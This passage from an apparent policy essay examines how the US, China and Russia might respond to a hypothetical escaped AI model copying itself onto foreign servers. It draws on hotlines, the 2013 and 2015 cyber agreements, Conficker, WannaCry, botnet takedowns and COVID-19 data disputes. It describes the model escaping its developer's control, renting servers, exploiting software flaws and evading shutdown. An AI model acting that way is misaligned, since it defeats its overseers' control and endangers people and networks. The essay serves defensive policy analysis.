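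They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent response on a large scale. The Hugging Face and Australian break-ins would probably not have met this definition. An escaped model that was copying itself might meet it, because the definition covers danger as well as actual harm. But officials could argue over that for some time, and the danger is hardest to see in the early hours, when there are few copies. A threshold based on the event itself, such as any model running outside its developer's control on servers in the other country, would be easier to apply.

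The rule that incidents clearly attributed to a hostile state should go through other mechanisms creates another problem. To apply it, a government has to know whether a state was responsible, and OpenAI took 11 days after the Hugging Face attack began to recognise the agents as its own. If Beijing suspected a disguised attack, it could move the matter out of the AI channel and onto the lines that have gone unanswered before. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing to keep using the AI channel until both were satisfied that the incident was hostile.

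Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting smaller, with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even those. Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a developed domestic system for reporting AI incidents, but they argue against waiting for one because AI is advancing quickly and a channel takes time to set up.

### The channel in the three-country case

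Suppose that when the American model escaped, the channel existed in the form Karson and Koh propose. The company would tell CAISI, and the State Department would send Beijing a message in an agreed format. The message would state which model had escaped and when, which Chinese addresses it had contacted and what flaw it was using. A technical officer at the Cyberspace Administration could read it within minutes.

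That would be a large improvement on the alternatives. A call on the defence link requires 48 hours, and if a rogue AI's copies doubled every three hours, one copy could become more than 65,000 in that time. A staffed line with a known format would also have avoided the delay of almost 36 hours before anyone in the Australian government read OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

However, the State Department could not use the channel to send a warning until the company had noticed the escape and told the federal government. California's 15-day reporting limit would be far too slow, and those reports go to the state government. A federal rule requiring developers to call CAISI within an hour might save more time than any improvement to the channel with Beijing.

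The channel also would not oblige either government to act on a warning. Beijing could acknowledge the message and do nothing, or delete most copies of the AI and keep one, without breaking any commitment, because neither side would have promised to disconnect a server, share what it found or report when the work was done. The officer who read the warning would also need the authority to act on it, or at least a quick way to reach someone who had it. The two governments could agree on some of this in advance without a treaty. Each could say, for instance, which agency would check the addresses in a warning and how soon it would send a first reply, even if only to say that the check had begun.

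Because a warning is easy to send, Beijing would still have to judge whether to believe it. Regular use of the channel would help a little. If Chinese engineers had received 20 minor notices over two years and found the technical details correct each time, they would have some reason to trust the 21st. That evidence would be limited, because a government planning a deception would also send honest notices until it needed a false one. But a good record would at least show that the American staff were competent, which makes an honest mistake less likely.

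### Nothing similar with Russia

There appears to be no AI incident channel between Washington and Moscow. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on the same day as the Trump–Xi summit. The four points of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) cover the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. The presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

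Karson and Koh would leave Russia out, at least at first. The US and China lead in the most advanced AI, and a channel with few members is easier to run and less exposed to competing political aims. Their proposal makes sense if the main danger is that an American or Chinese model will escape. But a model that escapes in California can rent a server in Moscow as easily as one in Shanghai, so Russia's weaker position in AI doesn't make its cooperation less necessary.

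In the three-country case, Washington would have to fall back on its embassy, the leaders' line, the nuclear centres or the 2013 cyber-incident line to warn Moscow. The nuclear centres might be the best choice, because their staff are on duty at all hours and are used to hearing from each other. But they have no format for reporting an escaped AI, and an unusual message from one could alarm the people who received it. Washington might also ask Beijing to pass the warning on, as Kosygin did for Johnson in 1967. Moscow would probably be less suspicious of a warning from Beijing, although Chinese officials would have to believe the warning first.

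## What became of the US–China and US–Russia cyber agreements

The AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing has no track record yet. The closest evidence of how the United States, China and Russia would treat such a commitment comes from two older agreements on hacking, which the United States made with Russia in 2013 and with China in 2015. In both, the governments promised things that a rogue AI would make urgent, such as technical warnings and help against attacks coming from the other country's territory.

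### The 2013 package with Russia

Presidents Obama and Putin announced the US–Russia agreement in June 2013, at a summit in Northern Ireland. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes its purpose as reducing the chance of a misunderstood cyber incident causing a crisis. The two countries' computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with break-ins, would regularly exchange information about malware that seemed to come from each other's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal questions about serious incidents. A secure voice line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, and a working group would discuss new threats.

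The working group first met that November. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the US stopped attending meetings of the presidential commission to which the group belonged, RFE/RL reported. But Grigsby writes in *Russia Wants a Deal with the United States on Cyber Issues* that American officials kept meeting Russian cyber experts while cutting cooperation in other areas. When the two sides met in Geneva in April 2016 to review the 2013 measures, a State Department official told SC Magazine that the meeting was "not a restart" of the working group.

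### The warning of October 2016

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, Washington used the risk reduction centres to warn Moscow against interfering. American intelligence agencies had already publicly blamed the Russian government for stealing emails from political organisations. They had also seen someone probing state election systems, mostly from servers run by a Russian company, but were not ready to blame Moscow for that. In the part of the message that NBC News quoted, the US said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace and that it would hold Russia to that law.

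Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, described the exchange in The Daily Beast's *This Hotline Could Keep the U.S. and Russia From Cyberwar*. Officials spent weeks discussing when and how to contact Russia, and staff fitted the text into a template the two governments had agreed on in advance. A couple of days after they sent it, Moscow replied that it needed more information. Daniel remembered the exchange ending there, but the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that each side had sent four messages, and that only three of the eight had any substance. Washington sent more technical details, and Moscow denied any connection and said it had suffered some of the same activity.

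The hacking continued. Days before the election, according to the committee, Russian military intelligence officers sent more than 100 emails carrying malware to election officials and organisations in Florida. Avril Haines, a senior adviser to Obama, believed that an earlier personal warning from Obama to Putin had deterred Russia from tampering with the vote itself. This is hard to check without knowing whether Russia had planned to tamper with it.

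The 2016 exchange is weaker evidence about an AI emergency than it first appears. Electrospaces' *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) recounts that governments had designed the channel for technical questions about particular intrusions, but Washington used it to deliver a threat. One intelligence official called the threat "muddled" because it specified no clear limit or penalty. Washington was also accusing the government it was writing to, whereas in the three-country case it would be admitting an American failure, which Moscow would have less reason to deny. Moscow's request for more information is more worrying, because it is a reasonable reply to almost any warning and took two days to arrive.

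Messages sent over the channel also did not stay private. Within seven weeks, anonymous American officials had described the message to reporters. Andrey Krutskikh, Putin's representative on information security, wrote in The Jakarta Post (2019) that Moscow had offered to publish the whole correspondence and that Washington had refused. Beijing would be slower to report where an AI's copies had entered its networks if it expected American officials to leak the report to the press.

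Krutskikh wrote that the two governments had used the channel more than once, whereas *The Daily Beast* reported only one use. Either way, they used it little. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) gives figures obtained from the American centre, which exchanged 26 cyber messages from 2017 to 2022, including messages to other members of a European security organisation. Over the same six years, the centre exchanged almost 12,900 notices under the New START nuclear treaty.

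### The ransomware talks

Contact picked up again in 2021 because of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. That spring, criminal gangs that American officials linked to Russia halted the Colonial pipeline, a major fuel line, and plants owned by the meat company JBS. When President Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June, Biden gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he wanted off limits to attack, and the two agreed to start expert talks. Digital Watch's *Cyber detente and the Biden-Putin Summit*, which tracked the results month by month, found in September that Russia had done little about the gangs. By November the two countries had jointly submitted a draft resolution on cybersecurity to the United Nations.

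On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's security service, announced that it had detained 14 people connected with REvil, the gang behind the JBS attack, after an American request. An American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. This is the closest the three governments' cyber agreements have come to what Washington would want in an AI emergency, because Moscow acted inside Russia on American information.

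It was also an easy case for Moscow, because the suspects were criminals whom Russia could give up without exposing its own operations. The FSB arrested them seven months after the summit, while Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine. Moscow may have wanted to show Washington the cooperation it stood to lose.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The US left the joint working group the next month, according to Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, whose post was the Russian end of the 2013 voice line. He told Russian interviewers, TASS reported, that the two sides had exchanged lists of critical infrastructure and that Moscow had just proposed joint measures to protect it. This is Russia's account, though Digital Watch also records a US withdrawal. In December 2025 Khramov still blamed Washington and said that cooperation could resume under a 1999 treaty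 on legal assistance if the US wanted it (Interfax (2025)).

### The 2015 pledge with China

The agreement with China came out of a dispute about hacking. In May 2014 the US charged five Chinese military officers with breaking into American companies, and Beijing responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. By September 2015 the Obama administration was openly preparing sanctions. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month, and on 25 September he and Obama announced a deal.

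The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) says that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of intellectual property to give companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for military or political purposes. Stealing the design of a navigation system would therefore break it if the design went to a Chinese manufacturer, but not if it went only to the Chinese air force, and an outsider who saw the theft could rarely tell where the design had gone. The pledge also did not cover breaking into power or water systems to prepare for sabotage, which American officials later said was Volt Typhoon's aim.

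A less famous part of the deal is more relevant to a rogue AI. Each government agreed to respond promptly to the other's requests for information and, as far as its laws allowed, to help "mitigate malicious cyber activity emanating from their territory." If copies of an escaped model were attacking American networks from rented Chinese servers, Washington could cite this commitment to Beijing.

The deal also called for ministers to meet twice a year to check whether the promise was being kept, by reviewing how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests. Officials could raise disagreements about a request over a hotline. The two governments have announced no similar review for the AI incident channel.

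### How much the hacking fell

The best public measurement of what followed is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, counted successful network break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. It drew on its own investigations, the client networks it monitored and alerts from its products. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 break-ins, 182 of them in the US. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported a 90 percent drop in two years.

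But the pledge can't have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye suggested several other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces, bringing their hackers under tighter central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. Researchers had publicly exposed Chinese groups, and the US had begun to bring charges and threaten sanctions. The count fell further just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

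The hackers might also simply have become better at hiding. A fall in detected break-ins combines two changes:

detected ratio = actual ratio × detection ratio

Detected break-ins fell to about a tenth of their earlier number. If FireEye's chance of spotting a break-in had halved, the actual number would still have fallen by about 80 percent (0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2). To explain the whole drop, the chance of detection would have had to fall to about a tenth of what it was. That seems unlikely across 72 separate groups, particularly as FireEye saw no coordinated change in their methods. Some real decline is therefore likely, although FireEye could have missed new groups altogether.

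International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that FireEye cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because its clean-up jobs had become smaller. FireEye is unlikely to have invented a decline in Chinese hacking that lost it money. However, its business would also have shrunk if the hackers had continued but stopped getting caught.

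Thirteen of the groups kept breaking into companies in the US, Europe and Japan after the pledge. One entered an American aerospace company's network in September or October 2015, around the time of the announcement. FireEye did not see it take any data, and a theft would not have shown whether the data was for commercial or military use.

### The 2018 charges

In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computers, and using that access to hack the firms themselves. Prosecutors said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 pledge. China rejected the charges, and neither man has stood trial. If the charges are right, some of the hacking had moved from the army, which Xi was reorganising, to more careful contractors working for the ministry, which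 is China's civilian intelligence service. The 2015 agreement had named the ministry as one of the Chinese participants in the ministerial dialogue.

By then the dialogue had already lapsed. Ministers held three rounds between December 2015 and December 2016. The Trump administration replaced it with a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017 and appears never to have met again. Neither government announced an end to the talks, but American officials no longer had a meeting at which to raise the accusation that the pledge had been broken.

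### Why contact stopped

| Contact | What happened to it | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| US–China cyber working group | Beijing suspended it, May 2014 | US charges over hacking |
| US–Russia cyber working group | Washington suspended it, spring 2014 | Crimea |
| US–China ministerial dialogue | Lapsed after October 2017 | None announced |
| US–Russia expert talks | Washington left, March 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine |
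| US–Russia missile launch notices | Continued | Ukraine did not end them |

Washington twice suspended cyber cooperation with Russia, and these were the only suspensions that clearly punished a rival for something unrelated to hacking. Beijing's suspension in 2014 was a response to a hacking case. Still, a cyber agreement offered little protection against disputes over other issues.

Officials gave up meetings much more readily than routine messages. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American risk reduction centre exchanged 2,073 New START notices in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, up from 1,704 in 2021. Cancelling a meeting is a visible protest that does little immediate harm to the government that cancels, whereas both militaries needed the notices.

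The agreements also seem to have worked best where a government had its own reason to do what it had promised. China wanted to avoid sanctions, and Xi wanted control of the army's hackers anyway. Russia could arrest a criminal gang without giving up much, at a moment when it wanted something from Washington. In October 2016 Russia had a strong reason to go on hacking, and the warning achieved little. But these are only a handful of cases, and it is easy to find a motive for compliance afterwards. A rise in hacking as soon as the motive weakened would be better evidence. The 2018 charges aren't evidence of that, because the hacking they describe began before the pledge.

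### Whether an AI emergency clause would last longer

Suppose Washington and Beijing added a clause to their 2026 agreement requiring each to check any address the other reported and shut down any escaped model it found there. Beijing would have its own reason to comply, since it would not want an uncontrolled foreign system on Chinese servers. In that respect the clause would be more like the launch notices than the pledge on commercial theft, which required China to give up something useful. But if Beijing wanted to keep a copy of the model, the clause would also require it to give up something useful.

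The meetings that supported the clause would be as easy to cancel as the earlier ones. Without them, the list of contacts would go out of date as officials changed jobs, and nobody would review how either side had responded. Luke Dembosky, formerly the US Justice Department's cyber attaché in Moscow, told *The Daily Beast* that hotlines fail without some trust between the countries. Krutskikh, on the Russian side, agreed that emergency lines need regular dialogue between the people who run them. The meetings could also stop when they were most needed. Washington left the ransomware talks within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, when each side had most reason to misread the other's actions, and an AI could escape during a crisis over Taiwan.

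The missile notices survived Russia's suspension of New START because they came under a separate agreement. Washington and Beijing could likewise protect the emergency clause by putting it in a short agreement of its own, so that either could leave the wider AI dialogue, or the trade talks that led to it, without giving up the clause.

Washington might not need a new agreement to send Russia the first warning. The 2013 arrangement covers any cyber incident of national concern, and the template Daniel's staff used in 2016 was written for such incidents. If the centres still accept these messages, an American officer could report an escaped model much as they would report malware, by sending its addresses and file fingerprints, and leave for later the argument about whether it was a rogue AI.

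## How rivals worked together against worms and botnets

The 2013 and 2015 agreements were promises between governments, but engineers and companies in the same countries have also worked together against malicious software, often without any agreement. The closest technical precedents for a rogue AI are worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another over a network, and botnets, which are large groups of infected computers controlled by whoever infected them.

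### Conficker's daily lists

The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. Many people had not installed the patch, and the worm infected millions of computers. At first it did little except wait for instructions. Whoever controlled it could have used the infected machines to send spam, steal money or overwhelm other networks.

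Older botnets received instructions from a few fixed addresses, which defenders could shut down. Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 web addresses, or domain names, every day. Its author could calculate the same list in advance, register one of the names and leave instructions there for the infected computers to collect. The computers accepted only instructions with the author's digital signature, so nobody else could take over the botnet by registering a name.

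Defenders could still register the names first. Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009) explains that researchers worked out how the first two versions produced their lists soon after each appeared. They pointed the names to sinkholes, servers that record which computers make contact but send no orders. According to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), the security company Support Intelligence was registering about 500 names a day at its own expense. It could not keep this up for long. FireEye had tried the same method against another botnet, Srizbi, but ran out of money and lost control of the botnet after about two weeks.

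In February 2009 the defenders met in Atlanta with ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and the registries, which manage all the names under an ending such as .com or .cn, began blocking Conficker's names themselves. The volunteers, who included Microsoft, the Russian company Kaspersky and the Chinese registry CNNIC, became known as the Conficker Working Group.

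The group needed CNNIC because the worm's second version used .cn domain names. Members had worried about China's cooperation and prepared the request carefully. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members, reports that the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a local holiday ended. They blocked every affected name. Some analysts believed they even took over names that already had owners, without checking first.

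But China sent the traffic from infected computers to its own sinkhole. The rest of the group kept its data at Georgia Tech, an American university that competing companies regarded as neutral, though Beijing is unlikely to have seen it that way. Attempts to share data between the two countries caused conflict in the group.

### From 250 names to 50,000

The worm's author was following the group's work. On 16 February, four days after the group announced itself, researchers identified a version that could receive updates without using the lists. Another version, which the Rendon Group calls C and Microsoft calls D, soon followed.

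| Version | First seen | Names per day | Endings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 8, including .cn |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000, from 1 April | About 110 |

Most of the new domain endings belonged to individual countries. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes how ICANN's staff began asking the registries to register or block the names. They had less than three weeks to reach more than 100 countries, and some of their contact details were wrong. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Some would not act without a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a one-day wait matters when the list changes daily. A few thought blocking the names would break their countries' rules.

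The great majority agreed, but some refused. According to the Rendon Group, the defenders blocked every name on 1 April, though this is hard to reconcile with the refusals.

The longer list made a single mistake less serious. Each computer with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, or one in 100. If the author managed to register *n* names that the defenders had missed, the share of infected computers that would find at least one of them that day was

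share = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If the group missed one name, the author could reach 1 percent of the computers. With 10 missed names the author could reach about 10 percent, and with 100 about 63 percent. Under the earlier versions, a single missed name could in principle have let the author reach almost every infected computer online. The group missed two or three names in March, which helped the author move nearly a million computers to version C.

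However, the longer list made each country's cooperation more important. If the names were spread evenly, each registry was responsible for about 450 a day. If the botnet's author could register 100 names in one uncooperative country, he could reach most of the botnet, even if every other registry did its job. A rogue AI could similarly survive other countries' efforts to shut it down if one country left the copies on its territory running.

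Even if every country cooperated, the author could still update the worm, because computers with version C could also pass updates directly to each other. About a week after 1 April, the author used this method to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. The update removed itself on 3 May, and the author appears to have done nothing further with the worm.

### The group's own verdict

Nearly everyone interviewed for the review thought the group had achieved its main aim of keeping Conficker's author from using the botnet for a serious attack. They gave much of the credit to ICANN and the national registries. But most of them were judging their own work, and nobody knows whether the author ever planned a serious attack. Some thought the publicity had frightened the author off, and others suspected that Conficker was only a distraction.

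They were harsher about cleaning up the infected computers, which one of them called an "absolute failure." A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still had one of the first two versions. The members were volunteers, many with full-time jobs, and they wore themselves out because they had not expected the work to last so long. By the end of 2009, some national registries had said they would stop blocking domain names.

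The US government had little to do with this effort. Members complained that it took information from the group and gave almost nothing back, and its computer emergency response team, US-CERT, did not join the mailing list until mid-March. Some members wanted more help from the government, while others thought a leading role for Washington would have politicised cooperation with other countries. China's quick agreement gives the second view some support.

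### WannaCry

WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, spread much faster. It appeared on 12 May 2017 and infected more than 230,000 computers in 99 countries within a day, according to Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry* (2017). Other counts put the number of countries at about 150. It got in through another Windows flaw using EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April.

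The British security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped the worm by accident. According to TechCentral, he saw it checking whether a nonsensical domain name existed, and registered the name for £8.50 to monitor the attack through a sinkhole. The worm shut itself down whenever it got a response from that domain. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) explains that Hutchins was meant to be on holiday that week. He did not need any government's permission to register the domain.

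Russia and China were among the countries hit hardest. DW (2017) reported that about 1,000 computers at Russia's interior ministry were infected. In China the worm reached 29,372 institutions, 4,341 of them educational, and stopped card payments at PetroChina's filling stations, according to Chinese state media cited in Fox Business' *The Latest*. China's national response team, CNCERT, found that by 14 May half of all infected addresses were Chinese.

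According to Zhao's *Cyber Attacks and Countermeasures* (2018), CNCERT raised its response to the highest of four levels at 20:20 on 12 May. The next day it analysed samples with two Chinese security companies and worked on defensive tools. At 15:00 on 14 May it published instructions, and it considered the spread under control. Beijing officials warned the same day of a version without the kill switch that Hutchins had found (TechNode, 2017), but no second wave followed.

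Li Zheng (2017), a researcher at a Beijing think tank, points out in *WannaCry Calls for Closer China-US Cyber Cooperation* that the American and Chinese response teams both issued warnings immediately. Li treats this as evidence that the two countries could share more, but the warnings were closer to parallel action than to cooperation, since Zhao's timeline mentions only Chinese partners. The teams did have regular contact. Asia-Pacific response teams, including CNCERT, exchanged data on infected computers and malicious addresses through a shared platform, and a mailing list with US-CERT carried more than 100 emails on threats that included ransomware. The nuclear risk reduction centres exchanged far fewer messages about cyber incidents.

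The accusations continued anyway. On 15 May President Putin, visiting Beijing, told reporters that Microsoft had blamed American security agencies for the attack. Microsoft had blamed the National Security Agency for losing the tool, not for releasing the worm. The Kremlin's *Replies to journalists' questions* (2017) also records Putin's complaint that Washington had rejected a Russian proposal for a cybersecurity agreement the year before. Li likewise argued that American cyberweapons had made everyone less safe.

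The US took much longer to accuse anyone. The NSA had reportedly concluded by June that North Korea was behind WannaCry, and Britain made that accusation publicly in October. The White House did so on 18 December, seven months after engineers had contained the worm. President Trump's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, called North Korea "directly responsible," according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). He explained the delay by saying that a wrong accusation would have done more harm than a fast one would have done good, according to The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*.

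### Police action against botnets

Police in rival countries have also shut down servers together. On 9 April 2015 officers in five countries acted at once against Simda, a botnet of more than 770,000 computers that criminals used to steal passwords and install other malware. INTERPOL (2015), which coordinated the operation from Singapore, reported that Dutch police seized 10 of the servers controlling the botnet and that officers took down others in the US, Russia, Luxembourg and Poland. The FBI and the Russian interior ministry's cybercrime department both took part, and Microsoft and Kaspersky helped locate the servers.

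This was joint disconnection on a small scale, and it happened a year after Russia annexed Crimea and Washington left the two countries' cyber working group. It was also about as easy as such an operation could be, because Russia was one of the countries with the most infections, the servers belonged to criminals, and the police could prepare without the pressure of an emergency.

Russia was less helpful in the case of GameOver Zeus, a botnet of up to a million computers that stole more than $100 million, mostly from bank accounts. American and European police, working with security companies, took control of it in mid-2014. Its infected computers passed orders to each other, as Conficker's later versions did, so the investigators fed them false contacts that redirected them to the investigators' own servers. The US charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet and later offered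 $3 million for information leading to his arrest. He stayed in Russia, whose constitution bars the extradition of its citizens.

In 2015 the Dutch security company Fox-IT reported that someone had also used GameOver Zeus to search computers in Ukraine, Georgia and Turkey for intelligence material. If the searches were for a Russian agency, Moscow had a reason to protect the operator. This case and Simda suggest that a rival will switch off criminals' machines more readily than it will hand over the criminals. Russia went further in 2022 when it arrested members of REvil, but it kept the suspects in Russia. In the three-country case, Washington would be asking Beijing and Moscow only to switch off machines, which is the easier kind of help.

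### Whether the same conditions would hold for a rogue AI

Most of the people who acted in these cases were technicians who already knew each other. Even the police who took down Simda were specialists working through INTERPOL, who didn't need a broader agreement between their foreign ministries. The American company whose model had escaped could start the same way, by reporting the rented servers to the Chinese and Russian providers that own them. Providers routinely handle complaints about spam and fraud, and could close an account for breaking their rules without deciding whether Washington was telling the truth.

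Informal cooperation would probably work only until officials took an interest. A Chinese provider that knew it had an escaped American model on its servers would be unlikely to delete it without instructions. Informal networks are also easy to spy on. The Conficker group's mailing list had at least 300 people on it by late March 2009, and some members suspected that the worm's author was reading it. A rogue AI that had broken into one member's email could read such a list too.

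Cooperation was also easier because no government had to accept an accusation before acting. Conficker's author was unknown, and the Simda operation targeted criminals. WannaCry is a harder test, because Beijing and Moscow knew the attack tool was American. They blamed Washington, but China still contained the worm within days, partly with patches from Microsoft. So knowing that a rogue AI came from an American company would not necessarily stop either government from removing it. But WannaCry was damaging Chinese and Russian computers, which an escaped model might not do, and Washington was not asking either government for a favour.

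Each participant worked on its own systems. Chinese officials blocked Chinese domain names and kept the traffic in a Chinese sinkhole. They handled the Nitol botnet similarly after Microsoft took control of a Chinese company's domain in 2012. Zhao reports that CNCERT helped the two companies settle, and the malicious domain names then led to CNCERT's sinkhole. Beijing could handle copies of a rogue AI on Chinese servers the same way.

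Conficker's defenders could verify cooperation in a way that governments facing a rogue AI could not. Anyone can look up a domain name, so the defenders could check whether a registry had blocked the domains it promised to block. Nobody outside China could check whether a provider there had deleted a model as it claimed. There was also little reason to cheat on Conficker, since few governments would have wanted to keep the worm.

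The defenders also needed no secrets from each other. Every infected computer contained a copy of the worm, and researchers anywhere could take it apart and learn exactly which domain names Conficker would try months later. Even an AI model's developer can't work out from its files what it will do next. Chinese engineers could learn something by testing a captured copy, but they would also want the company's logs and its knowledge of what the model can do, which the company and Washington might want to keep secret.

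Conficker's author took days or weeks to respond to each countermeasure, while a rogue AI might respond in minutes. More importantly, the defenders could make millions of infected computers fairly harmless by cutting them off from the author's instructions. Copies of a rogue AI would not need instructions, so every running copy would remain dangerous. Governments would have to complete the clean-up that the Conficker group failed to complete.

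At first, an escaped model would need accounts with server providers and a way to pay for them, and it might need software flaws to get into more machines. Providers and payment companies could take the role the registries had against Conficker by refusing customers who matched the AI's known accounts or behaviour. Microsoft and other companies could publish fixes for the flaws, which would protect Chinese and Russian computers even if Beijing and Moscow had not answered Washington's request.

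## What the COVID-19 pandemic showed about sharing data on a common threat

People could block Conficker's domain names without first deciding who was to blame for it. In the COVID-19 pandemic, governments faced a danger to everyone and argued bitterly about fault, as they might after an AI escaped. The disease killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and at least 20 million by the World Health Organization's (WHO) estimate. Even this common threat did not make rivals share everything they knew. China shared much of what other countries needed to fight the virus, but little of what might have shown where it came from.

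### What China shared

On 31 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission posted a notice about unexplained cases of pneumonia on its website, where the WHO's office in China found it. According to the white paper *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, Beijing began regular updates to the WHO on 3 January and on 9 January reported its progress in identifying the cause.

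The virus's full genetic sequence became public on 11 January 2020, which let laboratories anywhere design a test without waiting for a sample. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai whose team had sequenced the virus on 5 January, let an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, post it online before the Chinese government had published a sequence. The next day the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification," and the government submitted a sequence to the WHO. Other Chinese laboratories may have had partial or even full sequences in December 2019, according to the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), written by an international advisory group of scientists.

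China also let foreign experts in. In February 2020 a team of 25, including Americans and Russians, spent nine days studying how the virus spread and how Chinese hospitals and officials were responding. A second team, with 17 Chinese and 17 international members, spent 28 days in Wuhan in early 2021 studying the virus's origins. It judged that the virus had most probably reached people from bats through another animal, and that a laboratory incident was "extremely unlikely."

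### What stayed closed

The second team worked largely from material that Chinese scientists had prepared. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, told Reuters that the team had asked for the raw records of 174 early patients and received only a summary. According to the white paper, however, members saw all the places, people and files they had planned to see. At the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses, the team heard assurances about safety but did not inspect the laboratories.

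In 2021 Jesse Bloom, an American virologist, discovered that a US government database had deleted early coronavirus sequences from Wuhan at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. He recovered enough data from cloud storage to reconstruct 13 partial sequences, but they did not settle the question of the virus's origin.

In January 2020, Chinese investigators took samples at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped, but they did not release important genetic data from the samples until 2023. The WHO's advisers learned of the data from foreign scientists, who had found genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in stalls where swabs had also tested positive for it. The advisers called this the most compelling evidence of a possible jump from animals, although it doesn't prove that the animals were infected.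 The white paper instead attributes the market's contamination to infected people.

By June 2025 the advisers were still waiting for several things, and China wasn't the only government that had declined to help.

| What the WHO asked for | Government | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 virus sequences from early patients | China | Not released |
| Details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and their source farms | China | Not provided |
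| Health records of laboratory staff, and safety audits | China | Refused |
| Data behind intelligence reports on the origin | United States | Not granted |
| Data behind its own report | Germany | Still preparing the report |

### Two official explanations

The advisory group concluded in 2025 that the available evidence favoured a natural jump from animals to people, but could not say when, where or how this happened. It found no good evidence that anyone had engineered the virus. It could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, because it had not received the records needed to assess one.

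Politics affected even this cautious conclusion. The group's Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked for their names to be left off the report, and another member resigned two weeks before publication. One member who signed objected to considering a laboratory accident at all.

American intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin of the virus. By 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin, while the FBI and the Energy Department leaned towards a laboratory accident. The CIA had been undecided, but in January 2025 it moved to the laboratory explanation with "low confidence", according to CTV News' *White House touts COVID-19 'lab leak' theory on new website*.

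The Trump administration presented that explanation with much more certainty. In April 2025 it published *Lab Leak* (2025), a White House web page whose subtitle refers to the "true origins" of the disease. FactCheck.org's *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025) disputes that anyone could be so sure. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence went further with a press release, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (2026), which accused Anthony Fauci, a former American health official, of manipulating intelligence reports to hide his part in paying for the research.

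China published its white paper 12 days after the White House page appeared. The paper said that the study of the virus's origins in China "has ended" and suggested that the virus might have arrived on frozen food from abroad. China's National Health Commission (2025) said the next phase should be mainly in the United States, citing antibodies in 106 of 7,389 American blood samples from late 2019 and early 2020. The WHO advisers had found nothing new to support the frozen food theory and did not accept that the work in China was finished.

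### How data became evidence

Patient records that help scientists trace a virus can also help a court decide who should pay for the damage. In March 2025 an American federal court ordered China to pay the state of Missouri $24.49 billion for losses in the pandemic. China refused to take part in the case or accept the judgment. The health commission named this judgment and the White House page as the background to the white paper, so Beijing's fullest statement about its data was openly a reply to accusations.

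Suppose a government is deciding whether to release a set of records. Let *q* be the chance that they show it was at fault, *L* the loss it would suffer if they did, and *b* the gain from sharing them. It should release the records only if

*b* > *qL*

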